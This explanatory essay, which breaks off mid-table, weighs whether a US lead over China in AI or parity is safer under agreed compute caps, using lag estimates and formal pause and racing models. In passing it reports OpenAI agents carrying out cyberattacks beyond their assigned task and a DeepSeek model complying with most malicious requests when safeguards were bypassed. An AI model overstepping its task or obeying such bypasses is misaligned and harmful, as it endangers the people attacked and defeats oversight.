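# Whether a lead or parity between AI powers is safer under agreed limits

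## What a lead and parity mean, and how large the gap is now

US companies make the most capable AI systems, and their closest rivals are Chinese. Many researchers, and some of the companies, worry that the technology is advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. One proposed remedy is an agreement between the United States and China to limit how far and how fast each side goes. Any such agreement has to settle whether the leading country keeps its advantage or the other is allowed to catch up. People who want limits for the same reasons, to reduce accidents with powerful systems and the danger of war, disagree about which is safer.

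In a made-up case, Country A is the leader, meaning the country with the best AI systems, and Country B is the follower, its closest rival. A runs ten million advanced AI chips and B runs two million. A's delegation proposes that both stop where they are. B's delegation answers that this would make a temporary advantage permanent, and proposes five million chips each, which would require A to switch off half its chips and let B more than double its own. A's negotiators reply that their lead allows them to be cautious, because a country far ahead can stop to test a dangerous system without losing its place. B's negotiators reply that a country with no hope of catching up has good reason to cheat, or to wreck A's data centres before A's lead becomes permanent.

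### Why the cap would fall on compute

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI systems. Proposed caps usually apply to compute because an inspector could hope to count it. Few factories can make the best chips, and a data centre that holds a hundred thousand of them is a large building that uses as much power as a town. Ideas and trained models are harder to count, because ideas leave no comparable physical evidence and a trained model is a file that fits on a few disks.

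Compute tracks capability only loosely, which limits its use as a yardstick. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth of that for its R1 model of January 2025, and R1 scored 139 on Epoch's index of general capability, against GPT-4's 126. A month after R1, the American company xAI released Grok 3, which took nearly ninety times as much compute as R1 and scored about the same. These figures are estimates, and Grok 3 is an extreme case. But better methods get more capability from the same chips, so a cap on compute would slow capability growth without stopping it.

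### What people mean by a lead

The word "lead" can refer to several quantities, and one can grow while another shrinks. One is compute, the ten million chips against two million. Another is capability, or how well each country's best systems do on the same tasks. A third is the lag, or how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. Most published figures about the United States and China are lags, since "seven months behind" is easier to grasp than a difference in test scores.

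If a cap held both countries still for a year, the lag would grow by twelve months even though the follower's systems were no further below the leader's than before. This is because another year would have passed since the leader overtook the follower's level. A lag is therefore informative while both sides are moving, but close to useless as a unit for writing a treaty.

A negotiator would most like to know the catch-up time, which is the number of months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. It can be longer than the lag, because the follower has to make the same progress with fewer chips. But the follower also knows that the progress is possible and often knows roughly how to make it, which shortens the catch-up time. Much depends on diffusion, the part of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's ideas and models, whether by publication, copying or theft.

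The size of that part is disputed in China's case. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The main method at issue is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The FBI and two other US agencies made a similar accusation on 8 September, as The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. If the accusation is right, the measured lag shows how quickly Chinese companies can follow a leader whose models they can query, but it is weak evidence of how quickly they would reach the same level alone. If the leader paused but left its best model on sale, the follower might catch up within months, though it would probably take longer if the leader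 kept that model in-house.

### Parity and mutual vulnerability

Capability parity means that the two countries' best AI systems are about equally capable. Mutual vulnerability means that each country can disable the other's AI projects, whatever the gap in capability. The two are easy to confuse because the same people often recommend both and call the result "balance".

Parity and mutual vulnerability can each exist without the other. Two countries with equally good systems and well-defended data centres have parity, but neither can do much about a sprint by the other except sprint too. A follower a year behind may still be able to cut the power to the leader's data centres, corrupt a training run or, in the extreme, fire a missile, so two countries can be mutually vulnerable without being anywhere near parity. Nuclear deterrence did not require equal arsenals, only that enough weapons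 would survive a first strike to make the reply unbearable.

A weaker AI system can also be good enough to use in an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers used it to turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users into working one-click exploits, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the best American models in cyber capability. A browser exploit falls far short of disabling a data centre, but the result suggests that an AI system can do damage before it reaches parity.

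This matters because several arguments for "parity" require only that rivals be vulnerable to attack. One is that a rival's threat of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which rivals would sabotage any such bid. The argument that neither side will race if neither can win comes closer to requiring real parity. A cap on compute directly affects the capability gap, but it doesn't by itself make anyone's data centres easier or harder to attack.

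### Four ways to write the cap

- A freeze holds each country at its present level.
- An equal ceiling sets the same limit for both countries.
- A fixed ratio holds the two countries' permitted amounts in a set proportion, such as 2 to 1.
- Headroom lets the follower grow up to a stated limit while the leader stands still.

In the made-up case, A asked for a freeze and B asked for an equal ceiling. The other two options are the obvious candidates for a compromise. How many chips each country gets depends heavily on the numbers the parties write in.

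### The capability gap at the end of 2026

The most careful estimate of the gap between the two countries comes from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. To measure the lag, Epoch took the best Chinese model available on each day and counted back to the last date on which the leading US model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The data end in December 2025, so they are already old for this field.

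Newer figures mostly measure how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and 28 May 2026. For now, this lag is close to China's lag behind the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed. In the same data, Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, above the 149.1 of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is available only through Alibaba's servers. If a Chinese company began to keep its best model closed, or an American one published the parameters of its best, the open-weight lag would no longer approximate the national one.

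The four-month estimate also depends partly on a lenient test. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch required the open model's score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. A third method gives about seven months, because the average difference in that window was 8 index points and Epoch has the frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. None of these estimates is a mistake, but four months is the lowest. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, explains that such estimates differ because companies release models in jumps, so an analyst has to compare the follower with the next leader model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all of them.

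All of these estimates may be too low. Epoch gives two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and leading closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers who run open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

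Government testers avoid some of these problems by running the models themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only cyber tasks. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks. It therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models.

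The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science and software as well. CAISI placed the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall, a gap of six months, and level with Opus 4.6 in cyber, a gap of four months. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42 and 78. Some of the wider gap on PortBench may come from the test being harder, which would spread any two models further apart, but it is also what one would expect if developers were tuning for the public test.

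Chinese developers have estimated a smaller gap than outside evaluators have. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek as saying its V4 model is three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. In July, Moonshot AI claimed that its new Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire disputed this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, citing a joint assessment by the US and British governments, though he thought K3 was probably the strongest Chinese model to date.

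The latest measurements suggest a wider gap. On 16 October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the general lag could reach nine months as American laboratories block distillation and Washington cuts off access to rented chips. That is a trade-press projection and deserves less weight than the tests. The same article reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47 on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A recent change to the index's method had put Chinese models at a disadvantage.

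By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). A percentage of a test score is hard to interpret, however. Epoch's 8-point gap is only about 5% of the leading model's score, but it corresponds to between four and seven months of work. Rankings are also unstable. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, as The Korea Times noted, and ninth by September, although the model had not changed.

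China's best released models seem to trail America's by six months or a little more, and by perhaps four months on some cyber tasks. American companies' unreleased models would widen the gap, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

### The compute gap

The gap in compute looks much larger and is less well measured. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of about 33 to 1. Both models are from 2025. The ratio is about 7 to 1 between OpenAI's GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max "speculative".

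These figures are also for single training runs, while a cap would apply to a country's whole stock of chips, including those that serve customers and run experiments. A ratio between two models therefore can't be used as the ratio between two countries' stocks. It also isn't obvious which country some chips should count toward. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have been renting capacity to Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware reports, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases since that supply tightened. A treaty could count those chips toward the host country, where they are located, or toward China, whose companies use them, and the parties would have to choose between these rules before they could define a freeze.

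### Where the talks stand

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but not about a cap. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments' texts also provide for a channel to report AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination against AI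 safety risks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* judged that they announced no major breakthrough. Bessent gave the most specific result a day later, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

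## How a lead could be turned into time for safety work

A lead helps safety only if the leader gives some of it up. Suppose Country A's newest systems start to behave in ways their developers can't explain. A's companies stop training stronger systems and move chips and researchers onto finding out what went wrong, while Country B continues. A's government watches B's progress and lets its own companies resume shortly before B catches up. By then the companies know more about building the next system safely than they did when they stopped.

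For this to work, all of A's companies have to pause together, because a company that paused alone would mostly lose its place to a domestic competitor. Anthropic itself holds this view, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Safety researchers also have to be able to learn something useful from the systems A already has. A has to know roughly how long it can wait, which depends on the catch-up time and not on the lag. It also has to be willing to pause when the time comes, even though every month of the pause shrinks its lead.

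### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic argued in its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It described the American lead at the time as "at least several months". It wanted the US government to lengthen that lead by closing loopholes in its chip export controls and stopping Chinese laboratories from distilling American models.

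Anthropic argued that when laboratories are closely matched, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments delay regulation for fear of falling behind. It also expected talks with China on AI safety to go best when the United States has a large lead, because the lead gives it leverage. Anthropic added that it matters who is ahead. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

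Anthropic's May paper says little about pausing AI development. In its favourable scenario for 2028, the American lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, and democracies use the extra time to set the rules for AI. A country that used its lead to pause would see that lead shrink. The paper therefore argues for having a lead but doesn't commit anyone to using it to make time for safety work.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. This approach is known in the debate as pacing, and it stops short of a halt. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his position had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and OpenAI's agents had carried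 out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, to check whether it follows its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He thinks part of this step would need government support for legal reasons. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The plan requires that China not overtake the United States and its allies at any stage. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the size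 of the American lead limits how far democratic countries can pace AI development by themselves.

The lead limits how much time the leader can spend on safety work before its rival catches up, and it appears too short. Amodei wants a year or two, while the best estimates of the lead are around six months.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Export controls and rules against distillation would also hold back its Chinese competitors. However, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world in September 2025, which presumably cost it some sales. Its commercial interest is a reason to look for support from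 people who don't sell AI models, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Other critics question the premises. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter's reply to the May paper, notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the date has since moved to 2028. If it moves again, a lead built for 2028 might have to last much longer than planned. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination. The answer affects how long a pause could safely last. If falling behind for a few months would be tolerable, the leader wouldn't have to resume as soon as the follower got close.

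### Gan's model of a leader and a follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on the argument. It is a working paper dated November 2026, and its sole author is an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the draft, and that he checked the output himself.

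The model measures capability on an index from 0, where AI systems can automate the engineering work of building AI, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. It starts at 0, which AI has not yet reached. At full speed, the leader puts half of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers, and gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Progress accelerates because more capable systems are better at research, so the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

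Danger comes from two places. State hazard is the risk of having systems of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month that passes. Step hazard is the risk of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both:

risk per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

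Here F is the level of capability, h(F) is the state hazard at that level, k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the ordinary 5% share adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the risk at every later level by e^(−1.03), or 0.36. During a pause, capability stops growing, so the step hazard disappears. The state hazard continues, but it falls as researchers learn more. What they learn also reduces the risk after the leader resumes, when the systems are more dangerous.

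The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. This fits the common-sense point that a country has more to copy the further behind it is.

### Why a six-month lag can give twelve months of catch-up time

The length of the pause follows from that assumption. Call the gap at the moment the leader halts G, the follower's own research speed a, and the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month δ. With the leader standing still, the gap shrinks at a speed of a + δ × (gap remaining). Solving this equation gives the gap after t months:

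gap(t) = (G + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when the gap reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG/a. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG/a

The ratio u compares the follower's rate of progress from diffusion with its rate of progress from its own research, both at the time the leader stopped.

Suppose the gap is 100 points and that each month the follower's own research closes 3.4 points and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap. Before the leader halted, the follower kept pace by advancing 3.4 + 13.3 = 16.7 points a month, so its lag was 100/16.7, or 6 months. Since u is 13.3/3.4, or about 3.9, the catch-up time is ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months. The table shows the gap after the leader halts.

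| Months since the halt | Gap remaining (points) | Own research (points a month) | Diffusion (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

After six months the follower has closed more than two-thirds of the gap, but it has less and less left to copy, so the last 31 points take another six months. A lag of six months might therefore allow a pause of a year. Oddly, this also implies that a leader can pause for longer if the follower has been copying a lot. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would continue at the same speed after the leader stopped, so its catch-up time would equal its lag.

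The 12 months, however, are an input to Gan's model, not a result. He took both the lag and the catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group wrote in about a week in the summer of 2026. The paper estimated that the American lead was about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. With the six-month lag, diffusion has to account for 80% of the follower's progress in the simple formula above, and 81% in his full model, where research accelerates. The simple formula requires 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

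Nobody has measured that share. The House committee's conclusion about distillation would support a high figure, while the Chinese laboratories' denials would support a low one. The 81% figure may be too high, because it implies that China's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute even after tightening its controls, so China would have about 9% of the American amount. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so 9% of the compute gives about 30% of the speed. One of his variants sets the follower's own research at a similar 27% of the leader's speed and gives a catch-up time of 9.1 months.

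The formula assumes smooth diffusion, so it also leaves out the worst case for the leader, which is theft of a trained model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that AI companies can't currently prevent a capable state from stealing one. A successful theft would close most of the gap in a day if the thief knew how to run and improve the model.

### What the pause achieves in the model

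Gan simulated several policies for the leader, with a follower that keeps racing whatever the leader does. The table shows the probability of a catastrophe, by which he means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, and splits it according to whose systems cause it. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Leader's policy | Total | From the leader's systems | From the follower's systems |
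|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Full speed, but 25% of compute on safety | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 5% of compute on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 0.85% on capability research, 25% on safety | 67% | 4% | 64% |
| Older models only for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
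| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% |

A one-year pause by the leader alone cuts the risk from 80% to 29%, and a one-year pause by both countries cuts it to 27%. On these numbers, a leader whose rival needs 12 months to catch up could get nearly all the benefit of a one-year agreement by pausing alone. The case for a mutual pause is that it could last longer. A two-year mutual pause cuts the risk to 7% if both sides comply, while a leader pausing alone has to resume after 12 months or let the follower pass.

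Extra time alone does rather little to reduce the risk. If the leader stops for a year but uses its compute to serve customers, the risk falls only to 71%. Moving the research compute into safety raises the safety share of compute from 5% to 55%. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so by his formula this only slightly more than doubles the rate of learning, but a year at that rate reduces the danger at every later level to about a ninth of what it would have been. Without slowing down, the leader could still reduce the risk to 57% by raising its safety share to 25% with compute that would otherwise serve customers.

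These percentages depend on how productive safety research is assumed to be, and Gan based that assumption on figures from AI Futures Project as well. The group supposed, as an example, that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that good regulation could cut this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a simplified 12-month pause would produce the same reduction. The model is useful for comparing policies, but because Gan assumed a large benefit from pausing, it is not evidence that a year of safety work would be that valuable.

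The time gained from a lead might be worth much less if researchers need stronger systems to make progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that supporters of racing argue this because some dangers may appear only in more capable systems, and those systems could do part of the safety research. Amodei takes the opposite view of the near term, calling current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every level of capability. When he doubled the length of the takeoff to 36 months, the best time for the leader to pause moved from the beginning to nearly month 15, and the risk of catastrophe fell from 87% to 49%.

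The results are even more sensitive to what happens after the leader finishes. All the figures in the table are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the top of the index, for example through a "defensive intervention" by the winner, as Gan suggests. If the follower's programme instead continues to its own finish, the risk is 99% in a race and still 94% if the leader pauses for a year. The risk would fall to 62% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 47% if it kept its slower programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. So in this model a lead helps a great deal if the winner can shut down or contain its rival's AI programme, but rather little otherwise. Country B would have good reason to fear such an intervention.

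Exceeding the 12-month limit may also hurt the leader less than it seems. In a simulation where the leader stops advancing for 36 months while the follower continues, the follower overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the top first, at month 39.6, because its compute has kept growing and the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front. Gan's equations don't settle whether the leader could tolerate being behind in the meantime, which is the question Bauschard raised.

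### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that slows down instead of halting can stay ahead for much longer. If the leader advances at speed v and the follower's own research speed is a, the gap between them moves towards (v − a)/δ. As long as v is at least a, that value isn't negative and the follower never overtakes. If v is below a, the follower eventually passes the leader unless the leader reaches the top first.

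In the worked example, the threshold is 3.4 points a month, about a fifth of the leader's original 16.7. In Gan's full model, the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its compute to about 0.86% and keep its lead, but if it cut to 0.5%, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. The leader can cut this far because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, and because cutting research compute to a quarter only halves the speed of research.

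A leader that slows down can stay ahead and still lose much of the time it could use for safety work. Suppose the leader in the worked example slows to 5 points a month. The follower never passes it, but the gap settles at 12 points, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to just under three. If the leader then discovered a serious problem and wanted to stop completely, it would have less than a quarter of the original time before the follower caught up. Slowing to any speed below the original 16.7 points a month shortens the catch-up time.

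The timing of a slowdown also matters, and Gan disagrees about it with AI Futures Project, the source of his numbers. AI Futures Project favours a risk ceiling enforced by outside assessors. It would slow companies most in the late stages, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI systems could help with safety research. Gan's version of the ceiling reduces the probability that the leader's systems cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research reduces it to 68%. But if the follower races, the total probability of catastrophe rises from 80% in an outright race to 97% under the risk ceiling and 87% under the older-models rule.

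The reason is that both rules let the leader move quickly through the early stages and hold it back near the top of the index. This gives the follower time to catch up at the most dangerous levels of capability, where it learns about safety at half the leader's rate and has no restraint of its own. Under the ceiling, its contribution to the risk rises from 13% to 47%. Fixed limits on the share of compute spread the delay more evenly, and with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety, the total risk falls to 41%. Slowing further raises the risk again. With 0.85% for capability research, the leader's own systems are nearly safe, but the takeoff lasts 47 months, and almost all of the 67% risk comes from the follower.

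AI Futures Project anticipates part of this, saying that time at lower levels of capability may be preferable if companies are bad at preventing theft and distillation. The rest of the disagreement is about whether safety research becomes much more productive as AI improves. If it does, Gan's assumption of constant productivity understates the value of the rules that slow development late.

### Whether building a lead uses up the time it is meant to buy

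Anthropic wants a longer lead than the one assumed so far, but a country that tries to get it by developing AI faster has less time for safety work along the way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Researchers will probably have learned less about safety by the time any given level arrives.

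Suppose that Country A normally advances one step a month and sprints for a year at double speed, while Country B keeps to one step a month. At the end of the year, A is at step 24 instead of step 12, and its lead has grown by 12 months. If it now stops for an extra year, it will be at step 24 after two years, where it would have been without the sprint. A has therefore gained no time and has only moved a year of study from the earlier systems to the system at step 24.

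That exchange could still be worthwhile if researchers learn more in a year with a very capable system than in a year with weaker ones. But this assumes that B gains nothing from A's sprint and doesn't respond to it. If part of A's extra progress leaks to B, the lead grows by less than 12 months. If B also starts to sprint, both countries reach very capable systems sooner and with less safety knowledge, and the lead may not grow at all.

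Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing undermines a country's ability to stop. A government that has spent years telling its companies to go faster may find it hard to change course. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous capabilities or hidden objectives, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't hold the system back. Amodei (2026) similarly writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that control of a model depends partly on whether its developer is willing or required to hold it back.

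The best reply is that the leader can widen its lead by slowing the follower down. Export controls reduce the compute available for the follower's own research, and better security reduces the spread of the leader's advances to the follower. Neither measure requires the leader to develop AI faster, so neither takes time away from its safety researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include slowing competitors among a racing country's priorities, but their argument about lost time applies only to speeding up.

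In Gan's simulations, slowing the follower's own research by 25% raises its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and a leader that uses all of the extra time reduces the risk from 29% to 24%. Halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months and reduces the risk to 18%. This doesn't show that security is a better investment than export controls, because the two cuts differ in size and Gan doesn't model what either would cost. Small cuts of equal size have the same effect, with a 10% reduction in either the follower's own research or diffusion adding about 0.6 months.

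Those figures also hold the initial gap fixed, so they probably understate what security could do if it came early. In the worked example, halving diffusion while the leader keeps up its speed would let the gap widen from 100 points towards 200, with half of the widening done after about ten months. The lag would eventually double to 12 months and the catch-up time to 24, which would give Amodei his year or two. Halving the follower's own research instead would raise the lag only from 6 months to just under 7, but the catch-up time from 12 months to 17. If this is roughly right, a stable lag between Chinese and American models is poor evidence that chip controls have failed, because most of their effect would become visible only after the leader stopped.

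Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. The May paper cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But Anthropic also describes how much access China still has to restricted chips. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department's November 2026 restriction on remote access covers part of this overseas use.

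The AI Futures Project puts more weight on security. It argues that American companies can't yet keep out state-backed thieves, so if they sprinted to much more capable systems, China could steal them almost immediately. Slowing capability work while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a larger lead at the capability levels that matter most. Slower American progress would also give Chinese companies weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to copy. On this view, slowing down would make up for part of the lead it gives up, provided security improves in the meantime.

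The reply leaves open how the follower would react. Gan's follower is already racing and sticks to the same research programme whatever the leader does. A real government cut off from chips might spend more on its own chip industry and research, or on stealing models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that China is currently racing and worry that an opponent's efforts to win could persuade it to start. Export controls don't themselves shorten the time American researchers have at each level of capability, but they could lead to that if they convinced Beijing to race and Washington then felt it had to respond.

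## Whether a country that is ahead acts more cautiously

In Gan's simulations, the leader pauses because Gan sets its policy. A real leader would set its own policy and might use its lead to pull further ahead. Several economists and political scientists have built models in which each side does whatever serves it best, given what the other side does. Economists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if no side would do better by changing only its own choice. Most of these models find that a lead can make it practical for a country to be cautious, but they differ on whether the leader then chooses to be.

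### How the gap limits the leader's safety

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the powerful AI first. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a rival, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

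Suppose that Country A is ahead of Country B by a gap of Δ, and both know it. If A chooses safety s, B can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning would be worth about s − Δ to B, since that is the probability that B's system works. Letting A win is worth (1 − e) × s. B therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, or s ≤ Δ/e

A chooses the highest safety that satisfies this condition. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, that safety is 0.5, which leaves an even chance of disaster. If the gap were 0.6, A could take every precaution and still win. At exact parity, A's safety would be zero and disaster would be certain. This extreme result comes from assuming that the slightest edge always wins.

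This is the clearest formal support for the claim that a lead lets a country show restraint. But only the ratio of gap to enmity matters, so halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the gap. If A doubled the gap through export controls, but B came to see an American-style victory by A as twice as bad, A could not act any more safely than before.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study companies that commit in advance to donate a share τ of any extreme profits to good causes. This commitment multiplies the enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw), where w is how bad a company considers those donations compared with a disaster. If the winner donates half of those profits and w is 0.4, an enmity of 0.6 falls to 0.375. With the same gap of 0.3, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Governments would need an equivalent, such as a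 binding promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, but it might be hard to hold a country to that promise just after it had won a decisive advantage.

The formula can't show whether a six-month lag is large enough. It measures the gap in units of the speed a team would gain by abandoning safety, and nobody has measured that gain for the United States and China. Each team in the model also chooses its level of safety only once, so the leader can't slow down, see what its rival does and change its mind.

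### When each side knows where the other stands

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when the teams know less. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity and μ | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
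|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

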